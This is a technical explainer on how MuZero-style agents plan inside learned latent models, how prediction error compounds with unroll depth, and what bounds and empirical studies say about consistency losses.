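# Compounding error in learned latent models during planning, and whether consistency losses limit it

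## How a MuZero-style agent plans inside a learned model

Some programs that play games or control machines choose their actions by looking ahead in a model of the task learned from experience. The best known is MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2019. The model predicts one step at a time and uses each prediction as the input for the next, so a small early mistake can grow as the chain gets longer. Researchers call this compounding error. To limit it, several of MuZero's successors add a consistency loss to training, which moves the internal state the model predicted closer to the one the program computes from what actually happened next. How much this helps depends on what MuZero computes at each move and which mistakes its training penalises.

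MuZero is a reinforcement learning algorithm, so its agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. At each time step t, the agent is in some state, such as a chess position. It picks an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state. A policy gives each action a probability in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there if it follows that policy, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which was 0.997 in MuZero's Atari experiments.

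Model-based methods learn to predict what each action leads to, then plan with those predictions, whereas model-free methods learn a policy or value function directly from experience. MuZero's predecessor AlphaZero also planned, but its programmers gave it a perfect simulator of chess, shogi or Go. MuZero isn't given the rules, so it has to learn a substitute for the simulator.

### Three networks

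Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three neural networks and trained them jointly. The representation network h, or encoder, turns the observations up to time t into a latent state, an array of numbers that stands for the situation inside the agent. The dynamics network g takes a latent state and an action and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The prediction network f reads a latent state and returns two things: a probability for each action, called the policy prior, and an estimate v of the state's value. In symbols:

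z_t^0 = h(o_1, …, o_t)

(r_t^(k+1), z_t^(k+1)) = g(z_t^k, a_(t+k))

(p_t^k, v_t^k) = f(z_t^k)

The subscript is the real time step of the agent's last observation, and the superscript, called the unroll depth, is the number of times the agent has applied g since then. For example, the agent computes the unrolled state z_7^3 by encoding its observation at time 7 and applying g three times, and the encoded state z_10^0 by encoding its observation at time 10. If the three actions fed to g are the ones the agent really took, both states represent time 10. Most of the argument about compounding error concerns the gap between them.

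In Atari, the encoder takes the last 32 frames at 96 by 96 pixels, together with the 32 actions that led to them, and compresses them to a 6 by 6 grid with 256 channels. After that, g works only on this grid and never generates an image of the next frame. It is deterministic, so the same latent state and action always give the same result.

### One move

At every real time step, MuZero builds a new search tree using Monte Carlo tree search. Each node is a latent state. The encoder produces the root, z_t^0, and g produces every other node. Each pass of the search, called a simulation, adds one node, usually along a sequence of actions that looks promising. A simulation has three stages.

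In the first stage, selection, the search walks down from the root through the existing tree. For each action a at a node z the tree keeps a visit count N, a mean value Q and the policy prior P, and the search takes the action with the highest score under a formula known as PUCT:

Q(z,a) + c · P(z,a) · √(Σ_b N(z,b)) / (1 + N(z,a))

where c = 1.25 + log((Σ_b N(z,b) + 19653) / 19652), and the sum runs over all actions b at the node. The logarithm hardly matters at MuZero's scale, since c rises only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 visits. The second term is a bonus for actions that f favours and the search has seldom tried. Suppose 16 simulations have passed through a node, 10 of them through an action with prior 0.5, while an action with prior 0.05 has had none. The bonuses are then about 0.23 and 0.25, so at equal Q the neglected action gets its first look. MuZero rescales Q to lie between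 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest values it has seen in the tree, which keeps the two terms comparable whatever the size of the game's scores.

Expansion happens when the search reaches an action it has not yet tried at the current node. MuZero calls g once to get the reward and the new latent state, calls f once to get a policy prior and a value for that state, and stores all of these in the tree. In the last stage, backup, MuZero estimates the return along the path and averages it into the Q values of the actions it passed. For a new node three steps below the root, the estimated return from the root is r^1 + γr^2 + γ²r^3 + γ³v^3. Every reward and value in this sum is a network output rather than an observation from the real environment, and the networks compute r^2, r^3 and v^3 from latent states that g produced.

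MuZero does not enforce the game's rules inside the search tree. It removes illegal moves only at the root, where it can query the environment for the legal moves, and a search can continue past the end of the game. MuZero relies on its networks to give negligible probability to moves that never occur in the training data.

After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari, MuZero turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities by raising each count to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results. The temperature T falls from 1 to 0.25 during training. With counts of 30, 15 and 5, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and a temperature of 0.25 gives about 94, 6 and 0.1 per cent. The agent samples an action, plays it, encodes the new observation from scratch as z_(t+1)^0, and builds the next tree.

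Because of this last step, each search starts at unroll depth zero, so the error from repeatedly applying g builds up with depth in the tree but does not carry over to the next real move. A search with 50 simulations can reach at most 50 steps deep, and only if every simulation extends the same line. An Atari game can last 108,000 frames, which is up to 27,000 decisions in evaluation, where the agent searches on every fourth frame. If the agent carried one latent state through all of them, even a tiny one-step error would have thousands of steps to grow.

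A wrong value deep in the tree may lead the agent to play a losing move. Re-encoding the board afterward resets the latent state but does not undo the move. Search results also become training data, so the networks can learn errors made in the tree.

### One training update

MuZero stores the games it plays in a replay buffer: observations, actions, rewards, and for each move the search policy π (the visit-count probabilities) and the search's value estimate ν. To train, it picks a position t from a stored game and encodes the observations up to that point. It then unrolls the model for K steps along the actions that the agent really took, so that g receives z_t^0 and a_t, then z_t^1 and a_(t+1), and so on. Schrittwieser and colleagues used K = 5 throughout. At every depth the update compares the networks' outputs with what the game record holds for that moment:

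L_t = Σ_(k=1..K) ℓ_r(u_(t+k), r_t^k) + Σ_(k=0..K) ℓ_v(G_(t+k), v_t^k) + Σ_(k=0..K) ℓ_p(π_(t+k), p_t^k) + c‖θ‖²

Here u is the reward the agent really received and G is the value target. The last term, in which c is a small fixed weight unrelated to the one in PUCT, discourages large network weights θ. The reward sum starts at k = 1 because no action precedes the root, which is how Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, write it. In board games G is the final result. In Atari it is the sum of the next ten discounted rewards plus the search's own estimate of what follows:

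G_t = u_(t+1) + γu_(t+2) + … + γ^(n−1) u_(t+n) + γ^n ν_(t+n), with n = 10

All three networks learn from this one sum. The gradient from a bad reward prediction at depth five passes back through five applications of g and into the encoder. Training thus covers predictions up to K steps deep, with g applied to its own outputs. This should limit some of the compounding error within those five steps, but training does not directly check predictions beyond them.

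The formula has no term that compares z_t^k with z_(t+k)^0, so the loss does not require the unrolled state to match the encoding of the later observation. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021) point this out for both MuZero and Muesli, a related agent, in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*. In the basic algorithm, the update does not compute the later observation's encoding. The observations from t+1 to t+K affect the update only through the targets, because the searches that produced π and ν started from them.

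Training still links z_t^k and z_(t+k)^0 indirectly. When it starts from position t+k, it pushes f(z_(t+k)^0) towards the same targets π_(t+k) and G_(t+k) that it uses for f(z_t^k). The two latent states should end up giving similar policies and values, but they can be far apart in latent space, since f may map many different arrays to the same output.

Schrittwieser and colleagues deliberately left out the comparison. Earlier model-based agents learned to reconstruct the screen or predict future latent states, and they thought this used most of the model's capacity on detail that might not matter for choosing actions. They also objected to learning the representation, the model and the planner separately, partly because modelling errors could then compound during planning. They wrote that their agent "can invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". *A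 Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) still presents MuZero as its planning-oriented latent world model, which does not have to reconstruct observations.

### Value equivalence

The theory behind this choice goes by the name of value equivalence. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it through the Bellman operator, the basic calculation of value-based planning. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the operator gives

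T_π v(s) = E[r(s,a) + γv(s')]

which is the expected reward of one step plus the discounted v of the state s' where that step ends. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if this calculation gives the same answer in the model as in the environment for every policy and function in the two sets. With small sets, many models qualify. As the sets grow the class shrinks, and with all policies and all functions only the perfect model remains.

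Value equivalence is attractive because it can make better use of a model's limited capacity. Grimm and colleagues showed that the usual training method, which maximizes the likelihood of observed transitions, can miss a value-equivalent solution even when the model could represent one. In two small test domains where they limited model complexity, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained on transitions, and the gap was largest for the most restricted models.

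A year later, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), by most of the same group, proposed a weaker condition. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value function in the model as in the environment. Many different models can meet this condition even when the set includes every policy, and planning in any of them still finds an optimal policy for the real environment. This guarantee also holds when the set contains all deterministic policies and no others, where a deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same state. Features that don't affect value can behave in any way in the model. The paper gives an example in a grid world of four rooms, where the agent moves diagonally in the model but can't in the real grid. Every policy still has the same value in both because the differences cancel out.

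Grimm and colleagues proved that a simplified version of MuZero's loss (squared errors and no policy term), times a constant, is an upper bound on the squared proper-value-equivalence error for the policy that collected the data, under a smoothness assumption on the value error. The bound covers only that policy, not all deterministic policies. This matters for planning because search helps by evaluating actions that the current policy would not have taken. To cover more policies, they added a loss on stored past policies, and saw a small gain in median score over 57 Atari games. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, later measured how far trained models fall short on unfamiliar policies.

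Neither definition requires an unrolled state to match an encoded one. In a deterministic game, a perfect match at every depth would let the agent plan as well as f and the reward predictions allow, because f would return exactly what it returns on a fresh observation. A match isn't necessary, though, because the model in the diagonal-move example sends the agent to the wrong square and still gets every value right. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved something similar for random environments in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*. Under continuity conditions, a deterministic latent model can correctly predict the expected value of the next state even though it cannot represent the different states that might follow. The agent is harmed by wrong rewards, values or policies, so the distance between z_t^k and z_(t+k)^0 is at best indirect evidence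 of harm.

The drawback of this freedom is clearest in linear control. In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a MuZero-style learner whose only training signal is a cost that, in suitable coordinates, equals the squared length of the latent state plus a constant and noise. Rotating a vector does not change its length, so the encoder can settle on one set of coordinates while a dynamics model trained on one-step predictions settles on a rotated set. Every one-step cost prediction is then correct, but the predicted state is not a valid input for the next step. They fix this with a regression that rotates predicted states onto the encoded states of the same moment, which is very nearly a consistency loss.

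They argue that MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps ahead. This is plausible, since at the second step g has to work on its own output, but they did not analyse that case because the higher powers of the transition matrix make it hard. Unlike a single matrix, a neural network can also learn to handle encoded and unrolled states as two separate regions of latent space. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) reports roughly this in small trained agents, where the encoded and unrolled trajectories of the same episode drifted apart.

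## Why prediction error grows with the number of unrolled steps

When an agent applies g once to the encoding of a real observation, the result differs from the encoding of the next observation by g's one-step error. Applying g again adds a new error and enlarges or shrinks the old one. The error at depth 20 is therefore the sum of 20 one-step errors, each altered by all the steps after it. How fast the total grows depends on the size of the one-step errors and on how much g enlarges or shrinks them.

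### The bound

Write d_k for the distance between the unrolled state z_t^k and the encoded state z_(t+k)^0 of the same moment. Two assumptions are enough to bound it. One is that g, starting from any encoded state on the real trajectory, lands within a distance e of the next encoded state:

‖g(z_(t+k)^0, a_(t+k)) − z_(t+k+1)^0‖ ≤ e

Here g stands for its latent output only, without the reward. The other assumption is that g is L-Lipschitz in its latent input. This means that one step of g, under the same action, can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a factor L:

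‖g(z, a) − g(z′, a)‖ ≤ L ‖z − z′‖

Now consider the state that g would have predicted at step k+1 if its input had been the correct one, z_(t+k)^0. The actual prediction is at most L·d_k away from that state, because its input was off by d_k. That state is at most e away from the truth. Adding the two distances gives

d_(k+1) ≤ L·d_k + e

Both trajectories start from the same encoding, so d_0 = 0. It follows that d_1 ≤ e, d_2 ≤ e(1 + L), d_3 ≤ e(1 + L + L²), and in general

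d_k ≤ e (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

The sum equals (L^k − 1)/(L − 1), or k when L = 1. *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on planning with latent models, proves the bound in this form and requires the Lipschitz condition only on the states that the proof compares. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) points out that the next encoded state doesn't have to be an exact function of the current one, because the definition of e refers only to the real trajectory. This matters for MuZero, whose encoder may discard information.

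The table gives the factor that multiplies e.

| L | k = 5 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 57 | 1,164 |

When L is below 1, old errors fade and the total stays below e/(1 − L), which is 10e for L = 0.9. When L equals 1, old errors persist and the total grows linearly. When L is above 1, the total grows exponentially. At depth 50, the bound for L = 1.1 is 117 times the bound for L = 0.9, but at depth 5, the length of MuZero's training unrolls, it is only about 1.5 times as large. A model can therefore have low error over the training unroll length and still have error that grows exponentially at greater depths.

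The best-known version of this result comes from Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their version also covers random environments, so they measure the gap between two probability distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. They also show that the constant in the sum can be the smaller of the model's L and the real environment's L. The bound with the environment's L comes from the same argument with a different intermediate point, the real dynamics applied to the wrong state. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses that variant for latent models. Its drawback is that e must hold at the states the rollout visits, where there may be no data to check it.

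A model with a higher e can have a lower error bound at long depths if its L is lower. Take one model with e = 2 and L = 0.9 and another with e = 1 and L = 1.1. The first model's bound is worse up to depth 7 and better from depth 8 onward, and at depth 20 it is 18 against 57. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, found a similar pattern in trained networks. They studied a latent planner for simulated robot tasks. Unlike MuZero, it looks for an action sequence whose predicted final state is close to the encoding of a goal image. They replaced its dynamics network, a large transformer, with a much simpler model called SALT, in which each action applies a matrix and a shift to the latent state. SALT's one-step error was 1.5 to 2.2 times higher in the four environments. On PushT, a block-pushing task, its error was higher for the first four steps and lower after that.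 Averaged over the four tasks, the planner succeeded in 92.7 per cent of episodes with SALT and 82.7 per cent with the original network.

Accumulated error did not explain the whole gain, though. The biggest improvement, 26.7 percentage points, came on a task where the two models had similar errors over much of the tested depth.

### Why errors often stay below the bound

The bound describes the worst case. Asadi and colleagues prove that it can be exact, using an example in which the real system multiplies a number by K at each step, and the model multiplies it by K and then adds a constant Δ. Each step adds an error of the full size Δ, always with the same sign, and multiplies the existing error by the full K, so the errors never cancel.

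Zhang and colleagues write out the exact recursion, in which the error after a step is the new one-step error, plus the old error multiplied by the Jacobian of g (the matrix of its slopes at the correct state), plus a remainder due to g's curvature. L is the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch an error, over all directions and states. In a latent space with thousands of dimensions, errors point in many directions, and those that don't point in the direction stretched most grow less or shrink. A new error can also partly cancel an old one. *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) derives a similar identity for linear latent models and notes that the error need not rise steadily with depth.

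Repeated steps can shrink an error even when a single step can stretch it. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5) can lengthen a vector by a factor of up to 1.21 in one step, so L = 1.21 and the bound for ten steps multiplies the first error by 6.6. But the tenth power of the matrix shrinks every vector to at most 2 per cent of its length. The long-run behaviour depends on the matrix's eigenvalue, 0.5, which the bound does not include.

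Estimates of how much error is amplified per step can be loose in trained networks. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies models that predict the state of a graph, and estimates the amplification factor per step from the graph's connections and the model's weights. For a fully connected graph the estimate was 225, yet the error stayed flat between steps 4 and 32 and none of the three runs diverged. For a graph with a few heavily connected hubs the estimate was only 24, but all three runs diverged.

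Prediction error also has an upper limit when the latent state can only take bounded values. MuZero rescales each latent state so that its entries lie between 0 and 1. In Atari the state has 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 entries, so the Euclidean distance between two states is at most 96, whatever L is. This limit is of little help in planning, since a prediction whose error has reached it contains no information about the real state.

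### What drives the growth in trained models

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, varied the possible causes one at a time. Their models predict physical quantities such as angles and speeds directly, so they aren't latent models, but the setting has the advantage that the experimenter knows the true dynamics. Most of the controlled tests used artificial systems of the form

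s_(t+1) = A s_t + B a_t + noise

with three state variables. All the eigenvalues of A, which engineers call the poles, equal a number ρ chosen by the experimenter. Below 1, the system forgets a disturbance over time; above 1, it magnifies it. For each ρ they trained neural networks to predict one step ahead from 100 trajectories, then ran them on their own outputs along 100 new trajectories with the recorded actions.

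The poles mattered most. For clearly stable systems the error did not compound and soon settled at a steady value, with little difference between poles below 0.25. As ρ approached 1 the accuracy fell off quickly, and above 1 the error grew too fast to plot. The other factors did less:

- Noise in the environment raised the error but did not make predictions diverge faster.
- Going from 3 to 81 state variables made errors grow rapidly, but only because A itself became more amplifying. Once they capped the size of A, the growth rate no longer depended on the dimension.
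- Changing the network's size, or training on more than about ten trajectories, made little difference on these simple systems. On simulated robots the type of model did matter, but the best type changed from robot to robot.

The prediction error stayed bounded even for the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, where tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. This is because both the real system and the learned model stayed within a limited region. In many of the simulations the error levelled off, but usually at a point where the predictions were already useless for control.

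It is unclear how much of this carries over to MuZero. A robot's poles are properties of the robot, whereas a MuZero agent learns its own latent coordinates, and two encoders for the same game can give dynamics networks with different values of L. *SkyJEPA* (2026), on a planner for quadrotor drones, found that errors built up more slowly when the model predicted in a learned latent space than when it predicted the drone's physical state. The choice of coordinates can therefore help, but a game in which small differences have large consequences, such as whether a ball barely hits or barely misses the paddle, will be hard in any coordinates that distinguish the two outcomes.

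### Where the errors come from

The letters e and L hide several different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

L describes amplification by g, which can happen even when every input is familiar. Forcing L down limits this amplification, but the real dynamics may need a large L in places, as with the ball and the paddle, and a model that is too smooth gets those steps wrong. Asadi and colleagues tested this trade-off on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and on Pendulum. They capped the network's weights at various levels, which caps L, trained a policy entirely inside each learned model, and ran it in the real task. An intermediate cap gave the best policies on both tasks. Errors can grow under a loose cap, and a model with a tight cap probably cannot fit the dynamics, but Asadi and colleagues did not measure the two effects separately.

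Unrolling a model deeper than in training can give it unfamiliar inputs. With K = 5, MuZero trains g only on latent states of depth 0 to 4, but a deeper search feeds it states of depth 5 and beyond. The loss doesn't limit g's slope on those states, so L could be any size there. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes the same mismatch between short training and long planning in goal-seeking latent planners. If a state at depth 8 resembles those g was trained on at depth 4, the mismatch may do little harm. But models that predict raw screens can end up producing images the game could never show, and errors then compound severely.

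Unfamiliar action sequences are a problem even within five steps, because the model trains only on sequences the agent took. An Atari game that uses all 18 joystick actions has 18^5 (about 1.9 million) possible five-step sequences from each state. An agent with 100,000 steps of experience has tried at most 100,000 such sequences across all the states it visited.

*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) turns this into a counterexample. A game lasts H steps with two actions, left and right, and only the last action affects the reward, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. The wrong model uses the whole sequence of actions and predicts the same rewards, except that it predicts 100 for going right every time. Data from random play reveals the error only if it includes a game with no left moves. Each game has probability (1/2)^H of being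 one, which is less than one in a million for H = 20. Without such a game, a loss on predicted rewards is the same for both models, even though the data covers every real state and action well. A planner that maximizes predicted return would go right every time, expecting 100. Jiang's simplified loss has only reward terms and unrolls to the end of the game, so it differs somewhat from MuZero's, but MuZero is also trained only on the action sequences in its data.

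In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) train 100 models of the physical state of simulated robots, all on the same data. To guard against unfamiliar states and actions, they end a rollout as soon as the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in that data. MuZero cannot use this check because it has only one dynamics network.

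The policy can also increase the error by choosing actions based on inaccurate predicted states. When Lambert and colleagues let the controller choose its actions from the predicted states instead of replaying the recorded ones, the error rose about tenfold. MuZero's search is similar, since the policy prior at each node depends on an unrolled state. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's error, because a controller that acts differently would also reach different states in reality.

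Finally, the latent state may have lost information that the future depends on, such as the presence of an enemy that has left the screen. If two situations share a latent state but their next encodings lie a distance D apart, g makes the same prediction for both, so its error must be at least D/2 in one of them. Fixing this requires a better encoder, not more training of g. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that recurrent models gradually lose information from distant observations, which makes compounding worse. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the true state is generally hidden from an agent, so the agent has to update its beliefs as new observations arrive. It receives no new observations during an unroll. Randomness in the environment is also a problem for consistency losses, because there is no single correct next state for g to match.

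### From latent error to return

The search adds up predicted rewards along a path and finishes with a predicted value, so what matters is how much of the latent error reaches that sum. Suppose the reward and value predictions are correct on encoded states and Lipschitz in the latent state, with constants L_r and L_v. The reward for step i+1 depends on the latent state at depth i, so the error in a k-step return is at most

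L_r (d_0 + γd_1 + … + γ^(k−1) d_(k−1)) + γ^k L_v d_k

The first part sums errors that grow with each step. With L = 1 and no discount, d_i is at most i·e, so the sum is at most L_r·e·k(k−1)/2, which is quadratic in the depth k. The factor k(k−1)/2 is 10, 190 and 1,225 for k = 5, 20 and 50. With L = 0.9 the corresponding factors are 9, 112 and 401, and growth is nearly linear by depth 50. With L = 1.1 the factor reaches 11,139 at depth 50. MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997 barely reduces the sum, since a reward 50 steps away keeps 86 per cent of its weight.

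The quadratic part arises only when there are rewards along the way. In chess or Go the only reward comes at the end, so in most searches this part is close to zero and the error comes through the value term, which grows only as fast as d_k.

For an endless sequence of rewards, Asadi and colleagues bound the error in the value of a state by

γ L_r e / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL))

where L can again be the smaller of the model's and the environment's constants, and the sum only converges if γL is below 1. With γ = 0.997, the factor in front of L_r·e is about 3,200 for L = 0.9 and about 111,000 for L = 1. That is a worst case over an infinite future, which MuZero never unrolls, but it does show how much the bound depends on L. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gets a bound of the same shape for policies that react to the state, with extra terms for how sharply the policy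 changes when the state does.

### Jiang's objection

Jiang argues that all this gives model-based methods a worse reputation than the theory supports. The standard result, known as the simulation lemma, compares a policy's expected return in a model with its return in reality. The difference is at most

V_max/(1 − γ) × (average one-step error)

where V_max is the largest possible return and the average runs over the states and actions the policy really visits. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter, about 333 for γ = 0.997, so the error grows linearly with the horizon. Any method that learns from single steps does at least this badly in general, and popular model-free methods are often worse, with a quadratic dependence when they are used for planning.

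Other papers describe the error growth in the same theory as quadratic in the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, names the "horizon-squared compounding error" as a major issue. The two descriptions differ mostly in their units. If rewards can arrive at every step, V_max contains one factor of the horizon, so the error is quadratic in points but linear as a share of the largest possible return. Linear is the right description for a board game, where the result is a win, a loss or a draw however long the game lasts.

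Jiang blames the frequent failures of learned models in practice on the one-step error, not on its accumulation. The lemma measures that error by how far the predicted probabilities for the next state differ from the real ones. For a model that predicts a single next state in a deterministic game, this measure is 0 if the prediction is exactly right and 2, its maximum, if it is off by any amount. Practical models instead minimise a squared distance, which can be tiny even when the lemma's measure is 2. A small distance is good enough only if the model's value function is smooth, so that nearby states have similar values.

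The lemma is consistent with the recursion. If the value function is L_v-Lipschitz, the lemma gives an error of at most γL_v·e/(1 − γ). Asadi and colleagues also prove that values computed in a Lipschitz model are themselves Lipschitz, with a constant of at most L_r/(1 − γL). Substituting this constant for L_v gives exactly their bound from the recursion. The amplification now appears in L_v, the steepness of the value function, because a model that stretches small differences at every step can give very different values to states that start close together.

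Jiang's warning about distances still applies, because a consistency loss also penalises distance in latent space. Where the value function is steep, this loss can be small even when the predicted values are badly wrong. MuZero's own loss avoids this weakness by comparing rewards and values directly.

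## What measurements show about MuZero's predictions at depth

The bounds apply to any learned model and do not determine how large the errors get in a trained MuZero agent. Three groups have measured these errors in different ways. De Vries and colleagues compared unrolled states with encoded states for the same time step. He and colleagues compared the rewards a model predicts for a sequence of actions with the rewards the environment gives. Guei and colleagues made both kinds of comparison and also trained a decoder, a network that turns a latent state back into a picture of the board or screen, to see what a model predicts twenty steps ahead.

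### Two paths through latent space

De Vries and colleagues trained small agents on MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to reach the top of a hill. The car's position and velocity describe the situation completely. In the main plots, the latent state has four entries and is projected onto three dimensions so that it can be drawn.

In a plot of one successful episode, the path through the encoded states z_0^0, z_1^0, z_2^0, … and the path through the unrolled states z_0^0, z_0^1, z_0^2, … started at the same point, but the unrolled path then ran through a completely different region of latent space. The same thing happened in other runs and settings.

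The mismatch did little visible harm. All the agents reached the best possible performance on MountainCar, and they still solved it when they received a real observation only once every ten steps, even though the model had been unrolled for only three steps in training. The networks had evidently learned to give usable outputs in both regions. When the same group added a consistency loss, the two paths almost coincided.

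These plots don't give a distance for each depth, so the gap may have opened in the first few steps and then stayed the same, or it may have kept growing. Only continued growth would be compounding error. The latent space is also unusually small. MuZero's rescaling forces one entry to be 0 and another to be 1, which leaves only two entries to vary in a state with four. The same restriction barely affects an Atari latent state, which has 9,216 entries.

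Distances by depth are available for a different kind of latent model. *Does Depth Survive Composition, and Can a Router Use It?* (2026) reports squared latent errors on nine simulated control tasks, after one step and over a ten-step rollout. It also reports the error of the simplest possible prediction, which is that the latent state never changes. Four of the tasks are enough to see the range:

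| Task | One step | Ten-step rollout | Growth | Ten steps, "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, balance | 0.00033 | 0.0017 | 5.2× | 0.091 |
| Walker, walk | 0.044 | 0.185 | 4.2× | 1.706 |
| Hopper, stand | 0.175 | 0.301 | 1.7× | 1.336 |
| Quadruped, walk | 0.226 | 0.350 | 1.5× | 1.861 |

Ten equal errors would make the squared error 100 times as large by the last step if they all pointed in the same direction, and about 10 times as large if their directions were unrelated. The largest growth across the nine tasks was 5.2 times, so old errors must have partly faded or cancelled out. The task with the fastest growth also had one of the smallest errors. The quadruped's error hardly grew but was large from the first step, so a model can be inaccurate even when its errors compound very little.

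### Errors in predicted reward

He and colleagues tested whether the MuZero model's predictions are correct, without examining its latent states. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on Atari Breakout, all without a consistency loss. For Breakout they used the code of EfficientZero, a 2021 successor to MuZero that has such a loss, and removed EfficientZero's additions.

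They measured the value prediction error. For a state at time t and a sequence of h actions, it is the gap between the discounted rewards the environment gives and the ones the model predicts:

| Σ_(k=1..h) γ^(k−1) u_(t+k) − Σ_(k=1..h) γ^(k−1) r_t^k |

The value estimate v does not appear in this formula, so the test covers only the encoder and the dynamics network.

The first test measured how accurately each model evaluates the agent's own behaviour, meaning the actions it chooses after search, from states the agent visits. Horizons ran up to the training unroll length, which was 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. The error was close to zero at short horizons and rose steadily with the horizon in all three tasks. This is a favourable test, because training had covered all of these depths with data from the agent's own play, yet the models were still not value equivalent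 for the policy that had collected that data.

Compounding isn't the only reason the curve rises, though. Each extra step adds another predicted reward to the sum, so the total error would grow even if the tenth reward prediction were as good as the first. The measure also makes the models look better than they are. It averages over the action sequences a policy might produce before computing the gap, so overestimates on some sequences cancel underestimates on others. A tree search compares individual sequences, where the errors can be larger.

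In the second test, He and colleagues therefore looked at single sequences. At each sampled state, they went through every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole, which has two actions, and of 4 actions in the other two tasks, which have four. This gives 256 sequences per state in each task. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them and averaged the errors at each rank. Less likely sequences had larger errors in every task and at every stage of training they checked. The trend seemed to get stronger during training, possibly because the agent's behaviour became more deterministic and its data less varied.

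Jiang's counterexample relies on this weakness, and here it appears in ordinary trained agents. It occurs at depths of 4 and 8, which are less than the training unroll length, so a longer training unroll would not obviously fix it.

Random policies are of little interest to a planner, so the third test used policies that the agent learned during training. The group saved each agent at many points in training and used the model from one point to evaluate the agent's policy at another. They started from states that the agent visited when the model was saved, so that the starting states were familiar and only the actions varied. Every model was most accurate on the policy from the same point in training. Early models made large errors on later, better policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Searching deeper in a model won't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that the policy is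 better.

The effect was weaker in Breakout, and He and colleagues suspect that five steps are too few to see it. That seems right, because five decisions cover 20 frames, about a third of a second. The game gives points only when the ball breaks a brick, so two quite different policies will often earn the same reward in that time. When they repeated the test over 50 steps in all three tasks, the errors were much larger and the mismatch between models and policies was clearer. They attribute the larger errors to compounding, although a sum of 50 rewards also has more room for error than a sum of 5 or 10.

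All three tasks are deterministic and two of them are very small. The group also warned against applying the results to agents with extra losses. They suggested that a consistency loss might help a model generalise from scarce data by giving it a richer training signal, but they didn't test this.

### Turning latent states back into pictures

Guei and colleagues trained one model for each of five games: Go on a 9 by 9 board, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15 by 15 board), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. All the models used a training unroll length of 5. They trained the decoder together with MuZero's networks, using a loss that compared the decoded picture with the real one at every depth from 0 to 5. This loss also pushes g to keep whatever the decoder needs, so the models differ a little from plain MuZero. The effect on play was small. In Breakout the average score was 359 with the decoder and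 383 without it, and in Go the agent's Elo rating was 1,089 with the decoder and 1,000 without it.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* decoded latent states at depths 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 and compared the images with the real observations. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few steps but were blurred by depth 20. In Gomoku, blurry stones appeared on empty points even before any unrolling, perhaps because the board is larger. The Atari images got worse faster. Unrolling blurred the scores and small or moving objects, such as the paddle in Breakout, the ghosts in Ms. Pacman and the ball in Pong. In Breakout, the ball was missing even at depth 0.

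They then unrolled whole games by applying the dynamics function g to the recorded actions from the first observation to the end, which in Breakout can mean about 1,000 steps. In a two-dimensional projection, the decoded trajectory still followed the real one closely in the two board games. In the three Atari games it did so only when they predicted each state from the real observation five steps earlier.

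The table gives the rough scale of the plotted errors, averaged over 500 games from the end of training, taking the five-step and whole-game unrolls together. The first column is the mean squared error of the decoded picture. The second is the cosine similarity between the unrolled and encoded states, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The third is the squared difference between the values f gives for the two states.

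| Game | Picture error, up to about | Latent similarity | Value error, up to about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.008 | 0.56 to 0.58 | 0.1 |
| Gomoku | 0.002 | 0.52 to 0.54 | 0.2 |
| Breakout | 0.03 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 100 |
| Ms. Pacman | 0.01 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 1,000,000 |
| Pong | 0.001 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 1 |

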